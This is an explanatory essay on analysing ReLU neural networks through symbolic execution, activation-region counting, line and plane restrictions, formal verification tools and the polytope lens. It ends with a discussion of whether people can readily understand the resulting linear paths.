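These are worst-case results about networks designed to encode logical puzzles. They don't show whether counting is easier for networks produced by ordinary training, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms there. A program can count patterns with little memory by trying every on/off pattern in turn, using linear programming to check whether any input produces it, and keeping only a running total, but this takes a long time.

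### Algorithms that list every region

Stargalla and colleagues cite more than a dozen algorithms for counting or listing regions exactly. Several, including Gaines and Bi's (2026), start in one region and cross boundaries into neighbouring regions until they find no new ones. Joyce and Verschelde (2025) extended exact computation to networks with skip connections, which pass values around a layer.

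Hanin and Rolnick used a method that resembles symbolic execution. They kept a list of regions with their corner points and added the neurons one at a time. If a neuron's value has the same sign at every corner of a region, the neuron's boundary misses that region. If the signs differ, the boundary cuts the region in two.

Serra and colleagues instead gave the problem to an optimization solver. For each neuron, they introduced a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. They split the value that the neuron tests into a positive part h and a negative part g, so that the value equals h − g, and added the conditions

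0 ≤ h ≤ Mz and 0 ≤ g ≤ M(1 − z),

where M is a large constant. If z is 1, g has to be zero, and if z is 0, h has to be zero. The solver then searches for every combination of z values that some permitted input can produce, and each combination is one region. To avoid counting boundary cases twice, it also requires every active neuron to have a strictly positive output.

In this way, they obtained what they describe as the first exact counts for trained networks. The networks had 22 ReLUs in two hidden layers and classified MNIST digits. The counts covered all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The counting time depended on how the ReLUs were divided between the layers. With 19 in the first layer and three in the second, counting took about 450,000 times as long as with one in the first and 21 in the second.

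The number of ReLUs alone is a poor guide to whether an exact count is possible. Schlüter could build the complete tree for a census network with 40 ReLUs because it had only six numerical inputs and he restricted their ranges. Hanin and Rolnick mapped the regions of an MNIST network with 192 ReLUs, but only on a plane in its input space, where their estimate predicts only about 18,000 regions.

Better algorithms can reduce the time spent on each region, but listing every region takes at least one step per region. A single layer of 60 ReLUs can have 2⁶⁰ regions if its input is an image with more than 60 pixels. At a million regions per second, listing them would take more than 36,000 years.

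## What can be done when there are too many paths?

Schlüter and Nolte concede that exhaustive symbolic execution is "almost always infeasible", because most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons. Analysts instead look at only part of the input space, stop following some paths early, prove something about many paths at once, or group neighbouring regions. Each approach loses something that a complete tree of paths would provide.

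### Restricting the inputs

A precondition limits the analysis to certain inputs. If it fixes 783 of an image's 784 pixels, for example, only one input can vary, and a first hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can create at most 101 regions. Schlüter and Nolte point out that earlier work on symbolic execution avoided path explosion by fixing most of the input variables.

Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The power of typed affine decision structures*, use preconditions to restrict a network's tree to a chosen region of inputs. They place a small tree in front of the network's tree. The small tree passes an input on unchanged if it lies in the region and returns "undefined" otherwise. After composing the two trees, they delete every path that ends in "undefined". The region must be one that linear inequalities can describe, such as a box.

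In the example network with seven ReLUs, suppose a stays within 0.1 of 5 and b stays within 0.1 of 1. Then a + 2b − 6 stays between 0.7 and 1.3, and a − 2b stays between 2.7 and 3.3. Every test has the same result for all these inputs, so only one of the 13 paths remains. If a and b may each vary by up to 0.5 instead, a + 2b − 6 ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, so its sign can vary and two paths remain.

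The result is exact for inputs inside the box but doesn't apply outside it. When a network has many inputs, even a narrow box can contain a great many paths, because small changes add up. If a neuron has a weight of 0.05 for each of 784 pixels and each pixel may change by 0.1, the neuron's value can move by almost 4 in either direction.

### Following a straight line between two inputs

A line through the input space has only one dimension, however many inputs the network has. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, present ExactLine, an algorithm that divides the line between two inputs Q and R into pieces on which the network is linear. It works as follows:

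1. Store the line as its two endpoints, Q and R.
2. At a linear layer, apply the layer to the endpoints. This adds no new pieces, because a linear map turns a straight line into another straight line (or a point).
3. At a ReLU layer, find where each neuron's value reaches zero. If the value is Qᵢ at one end and Rᵢ at the other, this happens at the fraction −Qᵢ/(Rᵢ − Qᵢ) of the way along. If the fraction lies between 0 and 1, cut the line there.
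4. Continue with the next layer on each piece separately.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate a single layer with an invented loan network. Its inputs are age and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score and an extra premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7 · age + income + 3)
premium = ReLU(2 · age − 1.3 · income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects her income to rise steadily to $50,000 at 30. The value inside the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2 and reaches zero a third of the way along. The value inside the second goes from 4 to −2 and reaches zero after two thirds. So the score is zero until the age of about 23.3 and then rises, while the premium falls to zero at about 26.7. These two ages divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each.

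For a second layer, take the seven-ReLU network again, keep a at 5 and raise b from 0 to 5. In the first hidden layer, h₂ switches off and h₄ switches on at b = 2.5, so there are two pieces to pass on. The values at their endpoints are:

| b | First layer after its ReLUs | Second layer before its ReLUs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 8, −1, −6 | −8 |
| 2.5 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, −6 | 4 |
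| 5 | 15, 0, 0, 5 | 18, 9, −1 | 9 |

Only z₂ changes sign in the second layer. It goes from −1 to 4 on the first piece, so it reaches zero a fifth of the way along, at b = 0.5. The output is −8 up to b = 0.5, rises by 6 per unit of b up to 2.5, and rises by 2 per unit after that. The algorithm only needs to store the four points and their outputs, because the output is linear between neighbouring points.

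Each neuron can cross zero at most once on each piece, so a layer of d neurons divides a piece into at most d + 1 smaller ones. Two layers of ten neurons each give at most 121 pieces, compared with more than a million on/off patterns. The limit still grows exponentially with the number of layers, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found that most ReLUs never switch along a given line. ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

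Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to a network for ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The network either reports no conflict or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. On a line that varied the distance of an oncoming aircraft, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" in the middle of "weak left". Testing a finite sample of points on the same line missed it. A grid of lines also revealed a large area behind the plane where an intruder on the left can cause the network to advise a weak left turn, towards the intruder. A denser sample might have found both problems, but nobody knows beforehand how dense it has to be. The grid also leaves the spaces between its lines unexamined.

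**Averaging the gradient over many paths.** Integrated gradients is a popular method for measuring how much each input contributed to an output. It follows the straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. Each input's contribution is its total change along the line times its average gradient there. In the example with a fixed at 5, the gradient for b is 0 over a length of 0.5, 6 over a length of 2, and 2 over a length of 2.5. So b contributes 0 + 12 + 5 = 17, which equals the output's rise from −8 to 9.

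Software usually estimates the average from a sample of points. With samples at b = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate would be 0 + 6 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 16. ExactLine finds the pieces, so its answer is exact. On three networks for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that estimates with the recommended number of samples were off by 24% to 45% on average.

They also counted the pieces that the line from a black image to a test image crossed, which averaged about 2,600 in the smallest network and about 14,000 in the largest. The exact formula for one image thus applies to only a tiny part of that line. But getting within 5% of the exact contributions took only 90 to 280 samples on average, depending on the network and the sampling rule, excluding cases that needed more than 1,000. Many of the pieces evidently have little effect on the average.

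### From lines to planes

*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) extends the method to flat, two-dimensional slices. The algorithm starts with a polygon and computes each neuron's value at its corners. If a value is positive at some corners and negative at others, the algorithm cuts the polygon in two along the line where the value is zero. It repeats this until no neuron in the layer changes sign inside any polygon, then moves to the next layer.

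The algorithm stores polygons by their corners, which takes little memory even when a slice lies in a space with thousands of dimensions. This also limits the effect of rounding errors, because an error moves a corner only slightly, while an error in a stored inequality has a larger effect further along the boundary.

A plane can be divided into more regions than a line can, so the algorithm's worst-case running time is exponential, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found it very efficient in practice.

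They describe three uses:

- *Finding all inputs that lead to a given output.* For ACAS Xu, this gives a map of the advice for every position of the intruder on the slice, which took a matter of seconds.
- *Finding all outputs that a set of inputs can lead to.* They used this to check controllers, such as one that keeps a pendulum upright, over several time steps. In the same time, their method checked significantly more steps than Reluplex, an earlier verification tool, and it found that one of three controllers could violate its safety requirement.
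- *Repairing a network.* The map for ACAS Xu contained a band where the network advised turning towards the intruder. Changing five weights removed the band.

The repair has to correct infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur convert the network into an equivalent form and prove that, in this form, correcting a finite number of key points is enough. They report that repairing one slice often improved the advice on others, although the proof covers only the chosen slice.

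### Digits described by two or six numbers

Nolte and colleagues tried to prove that small changes to an MNIST digit cannot change the label a network gives it. They allowed every pixel to change by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Building a tree for all such images worked only for quite small networks, so they reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. An image's positions along the first k of these directions describe it in k numbers, which can be used to reconstruct a blurred version.

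They compare four ways to proceed:

| Method | What the tree covers | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the original network | every permitted change to the image | all but quite small networks |
| Change the image only along the first k directions | a slice through the permitted changes | any proof that no errors exist |
| Reduce every image to k numbers and reconstruct it before it enters the network | every permitted change, for the altered network | the original network and some accuracy |
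| Train a new network on the k numbers | every permitted change, for the new network | the original network and less of the accuracy |

For the altered and new networks, a proof about the k numbers implies one about the pixels. Each of the k numbers is a weighted sum of the pixels. If no pixel changes by more than ε, that number changes by at most ε times the total of its weights' absolute values. The weights form a vector of length 1 with 784 entries, so this total is at most √784 = 28. For the first six directions in MNIST, the largest total is about 20. A proof that allows each of the six numbers to change by 0.3 therefore covers all changes of up to 0.3/20 = 0.015 per pixel.

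An error found within 0.3 of the original in the reduced space may require pixel changes larger than 0.015, so it doesn't show that the network fails for changes of 0.015 or less.

Nolte and colleagues trained networks with five layers of ten neurons:

| Numbers per image | Accuracy on test images | Nodes in the tree around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 (all pixels) | 91% | none given |

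They used two numbers to examine the surroundings of an image of a 9 that the network classified correctly. The tree showed a nearby region where the network gave wrong answers. They picked an image from that region that the network labelled as a 5, though people can hardly tell it apart from the original.

The study shows that the method works, but not yet on an accurate network. Nolte and colleagues report that reducing the dimensions by a factor of ten, to roughly 78, still allows 90% accuracy. But the two trees they measured have only two and six dimensions, and the four extra dimensions made the tree about 90 times as large. They see no disadvantage in changing the network as long as it stays accurate, because in their view networks have no merit beyond their predictions. This makes sense for someone who is still designing a system, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision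 that an existing network has already made.

### Stopping a path early

Schlüter and Nolte propose partial TADS, which let an analyst follow some paths to the end and stop others early. Every leaf of an ordinary TADS holds a formula for the network's output, but a leaf of a partial TADS may instead hold formulas for the values in a hidden layer, together with the number of program statements executed so far.

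The seven-ReLU program has ten statements: an assignment, four ReLUs, another assignment, three ReLUs and the return. Suppose an analyst is interested only in inputs for which a + 2b is zero or less. The tree needs to branch at h₁, which is statement 2. On the branch where h₁ is on, it can stop there with the leaf

(a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b), 2 statements executed.

The analyst can then follow the other branch as far as necessary. To extend the stopped leaf later, the tool looks up the next statement, here the ReLU for h₂, and applies it. This replaces the leaf with a test and two new leaves, each numbered 3. All leaves share one stored copy of the program, so each leaf stores only a number to mark its place. Once every path has reached the last statement, the result is the ordinary TADS.

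A partial TADS therefore saves time and memory on paths that nobody needs. For an input that ends at a stopped leaf, running the leaf's values through the rest of the network still gives the exact output, but no formula links that output to the input. The approach also requires a way to choose which paths to follow, and a path that looks uninteresting may contain the error the analyst is looking for. Schlüter and Nolte call this incompleteness the core challenge. They offer partial TADS as a common framework for existing methods and leave applications to future work.

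### Bounding many paths at once

We may not need to follow any path if we only want to know whether a network has a certain property. Suppose the seven-ReLU network classifies an input as "yes" when its output is positive, and we want to check that it never does so when a is between 4 and 6 and b is between 0 and 1.

Interval bounds, the simplest method, give each neuron a smallest and a largest possible value, one layer at a time. In this box, h₁ lies between 4 and 8 and h₂ between 2 and 6, so both are always on, while h₃ and h₄ are always off. This excludes every subtree in which any of these four ReLUs is in the other state. In the second layer, z₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 2 lies between 4 and 12, z₂ = h₁ − 6 lies between −2 and 2, and z₃ is −6, so only the ReLU on z₂ can switch. The output, −z₁ + 3z₂ after the ReLUs, is at most −4 + 3 · 2 = 2, a bound too high to prove the claim.

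The bound is loose because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It combines the smallest possible z₁ with the largest possible z₂, but no input produces both. Symbolic bounds avoid much of this error by keeping formulas in a and b. They give z₁ = 2a − 2 exactly. For a ReLU that can switch, they use a straight line that lies on or above it. If the value v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, this line is

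u(v − l)/(u − l).

For z₂, with l = −2 and u = 2, the line is (a + 2b − 4)/2. The output is therefore at most

−(2a − 2) + 3(a + 2b − 4)/2 = −0.5a + 3b − 4,

which is at most −3 in the box. This proves the claim. The true maximum is −4, so the bound is slightly too high, but it was enough to settle both remaining paths without following either.

Another method, based on dynamic symbolic execution, checks the paths one at a time. It starts with the path that some input takes and uses linear programming to look for a violation anywhere on that path. It then reverses one of the path's conditions to find another feasible path, and continues until none remain. In the box, it would find a maximum of −4 with z₂ on and −6 with z₂ off. The results are exact, but the method must visit every feasible path in the region, while a good bound can rule out violations on thousands of paths at once.

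When bounds are too loose to prove a property, the property may still be true, so many verification tools split the problem into smaller ones and calculate new bounds for each. This is called branch and bound. The tool stops searching a branch once the bounds prove the property there, and it ends the whole search if it finds a counterexample.

### Splitting only where necessary

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early tool that put off splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex treats a neuron's values before and after the ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time. It splits the problem only if it has to correct the same ReLU repeatedly, creating one case with that ReLU on and another with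 it off.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a network has an input that violates such a property is NP-complete. Linear programming can quickly check whether an input with a given on/off pattern violates the property, but finding the right pattern is hard. Therefore, as with comparing two networks, no exact tool can be fast in every case unless P = NP.

The choice of split matters a great deal in practice. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1. A network computes max(x, y) as

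ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x),

and the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval bounds give a maximum of 2, and symbolic bounds give 1.5. Some tools respond by cutting the range of one input in half. However often they do this with x, the piece next to x = 1 still contains inputs on both sides of the line y = x, so the second ReLU can still switch. After n cuts, the bound for that piece is 1 + 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which is always slightly too high. A single cut along y = x solves the problem, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

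Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, looks for slanted cuts of this kind. It picks a ReLU that could still be on or off and uses that ReLU's symbolic bounds to cut the input space so that the ReLU is on in one part and off in another. When the lower and upper bounds differ, there may be a third part where its state is still undetermined. DCut also keeps the bounds it has already found, which often determine the states of other ReLUs.

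Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that cuts the range of one input at a time. Both tools checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which each have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the cases. In one case, it proved the property with 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut. Hjort and Rezine have not yet combined their cuts with a leading tool such as α,β-CROWN, which already adjusts its symbolic bounds to tighten them.

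Some tools give up exactness for speed by using bounds without splitting the computation into paths. Nolte and colleagues note that such tools never approve a network that violates the property, but may reject one that satisfies it.

All these tools are meant to prove or refute a property, not to explain the network. In the box with a between 4 and 6, the symbolic bound proves that the answer is always "no". It doesn't show that the network computes −2a + 2 in one part of the box, where b has no effect, and a + 6b − 16 in the other. With better bounds, a tool has to examine fewer paths, so it also provides less information about them.

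### Grouping neighbouring regions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) suggests interpreting groups of regions instead of single ones. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as an activation region. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a network. Researchers in this field usually look for meaning in single neurons or in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

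Treating directions as features has a different problem. In InceptionV1, scaling up a layer's activations can change the network's answer, even though their direction stays the same. If a direction stands for a feature, scaling should only make the feature stronger. But when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Larger values switch some later neurons on or off, so the activations take a different path through the rest of the network.

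Black and colleagues start from a hidden layer and record which neurons are on in that layer and the later ones. They measure the distance between two patterns by counting the neurons that differ. Regions that share a boundary normally differ in one neuron, so they should compute similar linear maps unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps, and they tested three predictions of this idea.

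Black and colleagues clustered similar activations in InceptionV1 and in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They judged each group's meaning from its images or text. Most groups had a single meaning, such as a type of animal, DNA sequences or a particular emotional state. In GPT-2 Small, grouping the on/off patterns also worked, although these patterns leave out the size of the activations. One group contained "http" and "https", and another different terms for patients in medical trials.

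These results fit the prediction but don't show that regions are a better unit than directions. Similar activations tend to have similar meanings anyway, which is why searching for an image's nearest neighbours works. Black and colleagues also looked for directions in the same models with a standard method, and most of the directions they found had a single meaning too. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so an on/off pattern doesn't determine an exact linear map in that model.

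**Boundaries are denser between different classes.** For pairs of images, Black and colleagues counted the neurons that differed and divided that count by the distance between the activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew towards the output. An untrained network didn't show it. This is better evidence that training places boundaries between meanings, though a small average difference is not enough to locate where one feature ends and another begins.

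If boundaries mark the limits of a feature, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues tested this by scaling activations in InceptionV1 up and down. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero. But when they scaled the activations up, the answer often changed in areas with few boundaries. They conclude that the evidence only partly supports the prediction, and that boundaries seem to mark only the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

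Grouping regions lets us describe networks with far too many regions to list, but it gives up the exact formula, because the regions in a group share a rough meaning while each has its own linear map. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the gains are worth the added difficulty. They also acknowledge that their approach does not yet divide a network into features that people can understand independently.

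## Is a linear path easier for people to understand?

The case for splitting a network into paths depends on the assumption that people can handle linear relations intuitively. Schlüter and Nolte state this in a single sentence and cite no evidence. Psychological experiments give the assumption some support when there is only one input. When there are hundreds, as with images, a computer can still analyse a path easily, but the path can contain more numbers than the network it came from.

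### What a linear formula makes easy

On any one path, the output is Wx + b. If the input changes by Δx and stays within the path's region, the output changes by

W(x + Δx) + b − (Wx + b) = WΔx.

On a linear path, each input has one fixed weight, so the effects of several changes add up. In the seven-ReLU network, for example, raising a by 1 and b by 0.5 on the path with the formula a + 6b − 16 adds 1 + 3 = 4 to the output. Many other formulas lack this property. The floor area of a room is its length times its width, so the effect of an extra metre of width depends on the length.

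Researchers usually consider linear models understandable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a convention of treating linear regression and decision trees as transparent, and random forests and deep networks as opaque. A TADS is a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf, so it seems to qualify as transparent on both counts. Schlüter and colleagues call it "as accessible to human understanding as decision trees".

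Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questions this convention because "interpretable" can mean several things. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand how its training behaves, for instance whether it always arrives at the same solution. Splitting a network into paths happens after training, so it doesn't affect algorithmic transparency, but it could make a network more simulatable or decomposable.

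Linear models do better on decomposability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts them as decomposable because the size and sign of each weight show what its feature contributes. The paper judges simulatability by mental effort, which depends on how much calculation a person has to follow.

### How people learn linear relations

Psychologists call learning a numerical relation from examples "function learning". In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked 108 students to predict how strongly an unknown substance would arouse people. On each training trial, students saw a bar showing the amount of the substance, set the length of a second bar as their prediction, and then saw the correct answer. For a third of the students, the correct answers followed a straight line, and for the others they followed an exponential or a quadratic curve. All 200 training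 trials used amounts between 30 and 70. Afterwards, the students made predictions without feedback for new amounts across the whole scale from 0 to 100.

The students extended the relation well beyond the answers they had learned, and their predictions had roughly the right shape for all three functions. They differed most on the quadratic curve. *Function estimation*, a later study of how people draw functions, reports that some continued along the curve while others stayed close to the answer for the most similar amount they had seen. DeLosh and colleagues compared four theories of how people do this, and the best fit was one in which people memorise examples, then use straight lines to fill the gaps between them and to go beyond them.

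This suggests that people use straight lines by default, but it doesn't show that straight lines are easier to learn. Byun tested that directly in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* and found that people learned linear functions more easily than power functions and other curves that only rise or only fall. *Function estimation* cites several older experiments with the same result.

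People also show this preference when they learn from one another. Psychologists arranged 288 students in 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs of numbers, and each later student learned from the previous student's answers. Within a few steps, 28 chains had settled on a rising straight line, including most of those that had started with something else. Three settled on a falling line, and one never settled.

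The preference is therefore mainly for relations in which more of one thing means more of another. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* cites estimates that, before seeing any data, people consider a rising line about ten times as likely as a falling one and hundreds of times as likely as a curve. The paper's own experiment is a reason not to make too much of these estimates. People learned about objects whose weight increased with size, and they treated the objects as a family just as strongly when the relation was an S-shaped curve as when it was a straight line.

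The evidence is also less favourable when people sort things into classes, as most networks in this field do. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as every test in a TADS does. *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* reports that people needed about 47 trials to learn a linear visual task and 24 to learn a non-linear one. The rats in the same study learned only the linear task. *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* cites two earlier studies in which people also found non-linear categories easier. Its own participants gave 73.5% correct answers on linear tasks and 58.9% on non-linear ones, but they always did the linear tasks second, so they may have done better because of practice.

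I take all this as moderate support for the claim about one input. It is much weaker support for the claim about paths, since a path through an image classifier has hundreds of inputs, the output could fall with about as many of them as it rises with, and the reader gets a formula instead of examples. The habit of extending straight lines could even mislead people. A path's formula holds only within its region, and someone who has just learned that b raises the output by 6 per unit may well expect this to continue after b crosses a boundary. Byun found that people similarly fell back on prior knowledge when they extrapolated, even after they had learned the function in training.

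### Small changes can still have large effects

A linear formula can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes, although Schlüter and Nolte say that a single path, unlike the network's data flow, is not sensitive to them. For example, if the output is 1,000x, raising x by 0.001 raises the output by 1.

Many small weights can have the same effect as one large weight, because slight changes to hundreds of pixels add up in a path's output as they do in a single neuron. Their combined effect may be enough to change the label, although a person might not notice a difference in the image.

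Schlüter and Nolte mention this problem, writing that symbolic execution can find adversarial examples within the same linear region as the original input, and that these are much more similar to the original than the examples other methods find. DeepCheck's single-pixel changes are of this kind, although the pixel could take any permitted value, so the change to it was not necessarily small.

Linearity makes it possible to calculate the sensitivity exactly. Suppose a positive output of the seven-ReLU network means "yes". At (5, 1) the output is −5 and the weights are 1 and 6, so if a and b both rise by the same amount, that amount has to exceed 5/(1 + 6), or about 0.71, to change the answer. The point (5.71, 1.71) is still in the same region, so the calculation is valid. No other change of up to 0.71 in each input leads to a "yes", because the only other path such changes can reach has the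 formula −2a + 2, which is negative there. Answering the same question with the original network would require a search.

### Weights can jump between neighbouring paths

The output of a ReLU network never jumps, but its weights do. In the seven-ReLU network, the test a + 2b − 6 > 0 separates two neighbouring paths. One has the formula a + 6b − 16 and the other has −2a + 2. Two inputs on either side of the boundary show what this means for an explanation:

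| Input | Formula | Output | Effect of raising a by one unit | Effect of raising b by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.99) | −2a + 2 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| (4, 1.01) | a + 6b − 16 | −5.94 | +1 | +6 |

The two inputs are almost the same, and so are their outputs. But in the explanation for the first input, a lowers the output and b is irrelevant, while in the explanation for the second, a raises the output and b matters most. These effects hold as long as each input stays in its region.

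The size of the jump follows from the way a ReLU works. When the ReLU for z₂ switches on, it adds its value, a + 2b − 6, to the calculation, and the last layer multiplies this by 3. The difference between the two formulas is therefore

3(a + 2b − 6) = 3a + 6b − 18.

At the boundary this is zero, so the outputs agree. But the weights still differ by 3 and 6, however close the two inputs are to the boundary. In general, the weights change by the neuron's input weights multiplied by its effect on the output. Black and colleagues relied on this product usually being small when they grouped neighbouring regions.

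Neighbouring formulas always give the same change in output for a step parallel to the boundary. For example, raising a by 2 and lowering b by 1 leaves a + 2b unchanged, and the output falls by 4 under both formulas. The formulas give different changes only for steps that move towards or away from the boundary.

A jump like this is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know why they were refused a loan, because two nearly identical applicants would get contradictory advice, even though both explanations are exact. An analyst can guard against this by reporting how far the input is from its nearest boundary, or by giving the neighbouring formulas as well, but either addition makes the explanation longer.

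### One path can hold more numbers than the network

Lipton argues that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. People can keep track of only so many numbers, so a very deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

His argument is fairly strong for paths. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and ten outputs is about the size of the one DeepCheck analysed. It has 8,140 weights and 40 biases, or 8,180 numbers in all. A path through it consists of a formula for each of the ten outputs and an inequality for each of the 30 ReLUs. Each of these 40 expressions has 784 weights and a constant, so describing one path takes 31,400 numbers, almost four times as many as describing the entire network.

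The description of a path gets longer because symbolic execution rewrites each neuron's computation in terms of the original inputs. In the network, a neuron in the third hidden layer has ten weights, one for each neuron in the previous layer. On a path, the same neuron's condition has 784 weights, one for each pixel. The network is compact because its later layers reuse the results of earlier ones, and this reuse is lost when each condition is written in terms of the pixels.

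When a network has few inputs, a path can take fewer numbers to describe than the whole network. Schlüter's census network has six numerical inputs once the sex is fixed, and four hidden layers of ten ReLUs. A network of this shape with a single output has 411 weights and biases. A path through it can be described with at most 40 inequalities and one output formula, each containing seven numbers, for a total of at most 287. Removing redundant inequalities reduces the total further.

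A path can be much shorter in practice when a question involves only part of it, or when it is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. For example, to see why one digit got a higher score than another, a reader only has to subtract one output formula from the other, which leaves 785 numbers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) repeats the common view that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones. But symbolic execution doesn't make the weights sparse, so if the network uses all the pixels, its paths do too.

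Lipton also points out that a decision tree can be very large even though each path through it is short, so a person may be able to simulate the tree on one input without understanding the whole. The pruned tree for men in the census example has about 41,000 paths, but classifying one man takes at most 40 tests. A TADS can therefore explain a single decision reasonably well even when it is far too large to explain the network's overall behaviour.

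### Inputs without a meaning of their own

In his thesis, Schlüter gives three reasons, besides size, why the internal workings of networks are hard to understand. They are distributed, which means that the network spreads one piece of information over many neurons. They are also non-linear, and they are sub-symbolic, which means that the numbers inside don't correspond to concepts that people have words for. He claims that his trees are free of distributed and non-linear representations, but he doesn't claim to have solved the sub-symbolic part.

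How easily people can understand a linear path depends on its inputs. For decomposability, Lipton requires every input to be interpretable by itself. Age, income and weekly working hours meet this requirement, but the brightness of the pixel in row 12 and column 15 doesn't. People can discuss a weight of 0.3 on income. A positive weight on the pixel means that the score rises when the pixel gets brighter. That description is exact, but nobody thinks of a 7 in terms of single pixels. People would say that a 7 has a horizontal bar at the top, and no part of the path refers to a bar.

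I also think the claim about distributed representations is too strong for images. The hidden neurons disappear from the formula, but if the network has learned to detect the bar of a 7, the evidence for this is still spread out, now over the weights of dozens of input pixels.

Even weights on meaningful inputs are easy to misread. In Lipton's example of flu and vaccination, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, since the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated. He also describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. In the data these patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. The weight on asthma correctly described the model, but anyone who took it as a fact about asthma would have drawn a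 dangerous conclusion. A path's weights also describe the network exactly, but they may not show how the inputs affect outcomes in the real world.

### Experiments with people

Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether people understand a model. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes. Two larger studies tested linear models in similar ways, but both came out before TADS, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

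Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people run small models by hand. Each person got a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear formula that the model turns into a probability) and a ReLU network with three neurons per hidden layer. The inputs were two, three or five numbers with no real-world meaning. Worksheets led people through the arithmetic for the regression and the network. They first worked out whether the model's answer was "yes" or "no", and then had to say what the answer would be after a small change to one input, without doing the whole calculation again. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried:

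| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns. The difference between the regression and the network was not statistically significant on the original input, so there is no evidence here that a linear model is easier to run by hand than a tiny network. The difference was significant after a change to the input, where a linear formula should help because the effect of a change is the weight times the change.

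Even so, 62% is not impressive. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, only about a quarter of people knew it for the regression, compared with about 7% for the network and 55% for the tree. One reason may be that the regression worksheet ended with an awkward formula for the probability. The sign of the sum would have been enough, and the leaf of a TADS has no such extra step.

The good result for trees doesn't apply to TADS either. Each test in the study's trees compared a single input with a number, such as "is a less than −64?". Each test in a TADS compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a number, which takes about as much arithmetic as a whole logistic regression. Following a path through a TADS means doing a series of these tests.

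Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performs on an input. Following one of their trees for five steps takes 17 operations, and ten steps take 32. People took longer on models with more operations, whatever the kind of model, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Slack and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy also falls as operations increase, but they found a clear trend only for trees. They suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, but they point out that only the networks were this large, so the cause may be the number of operations or something else about networks. A path with 40 tests on six inputs would take up to 240 multiplications for the tests alone.

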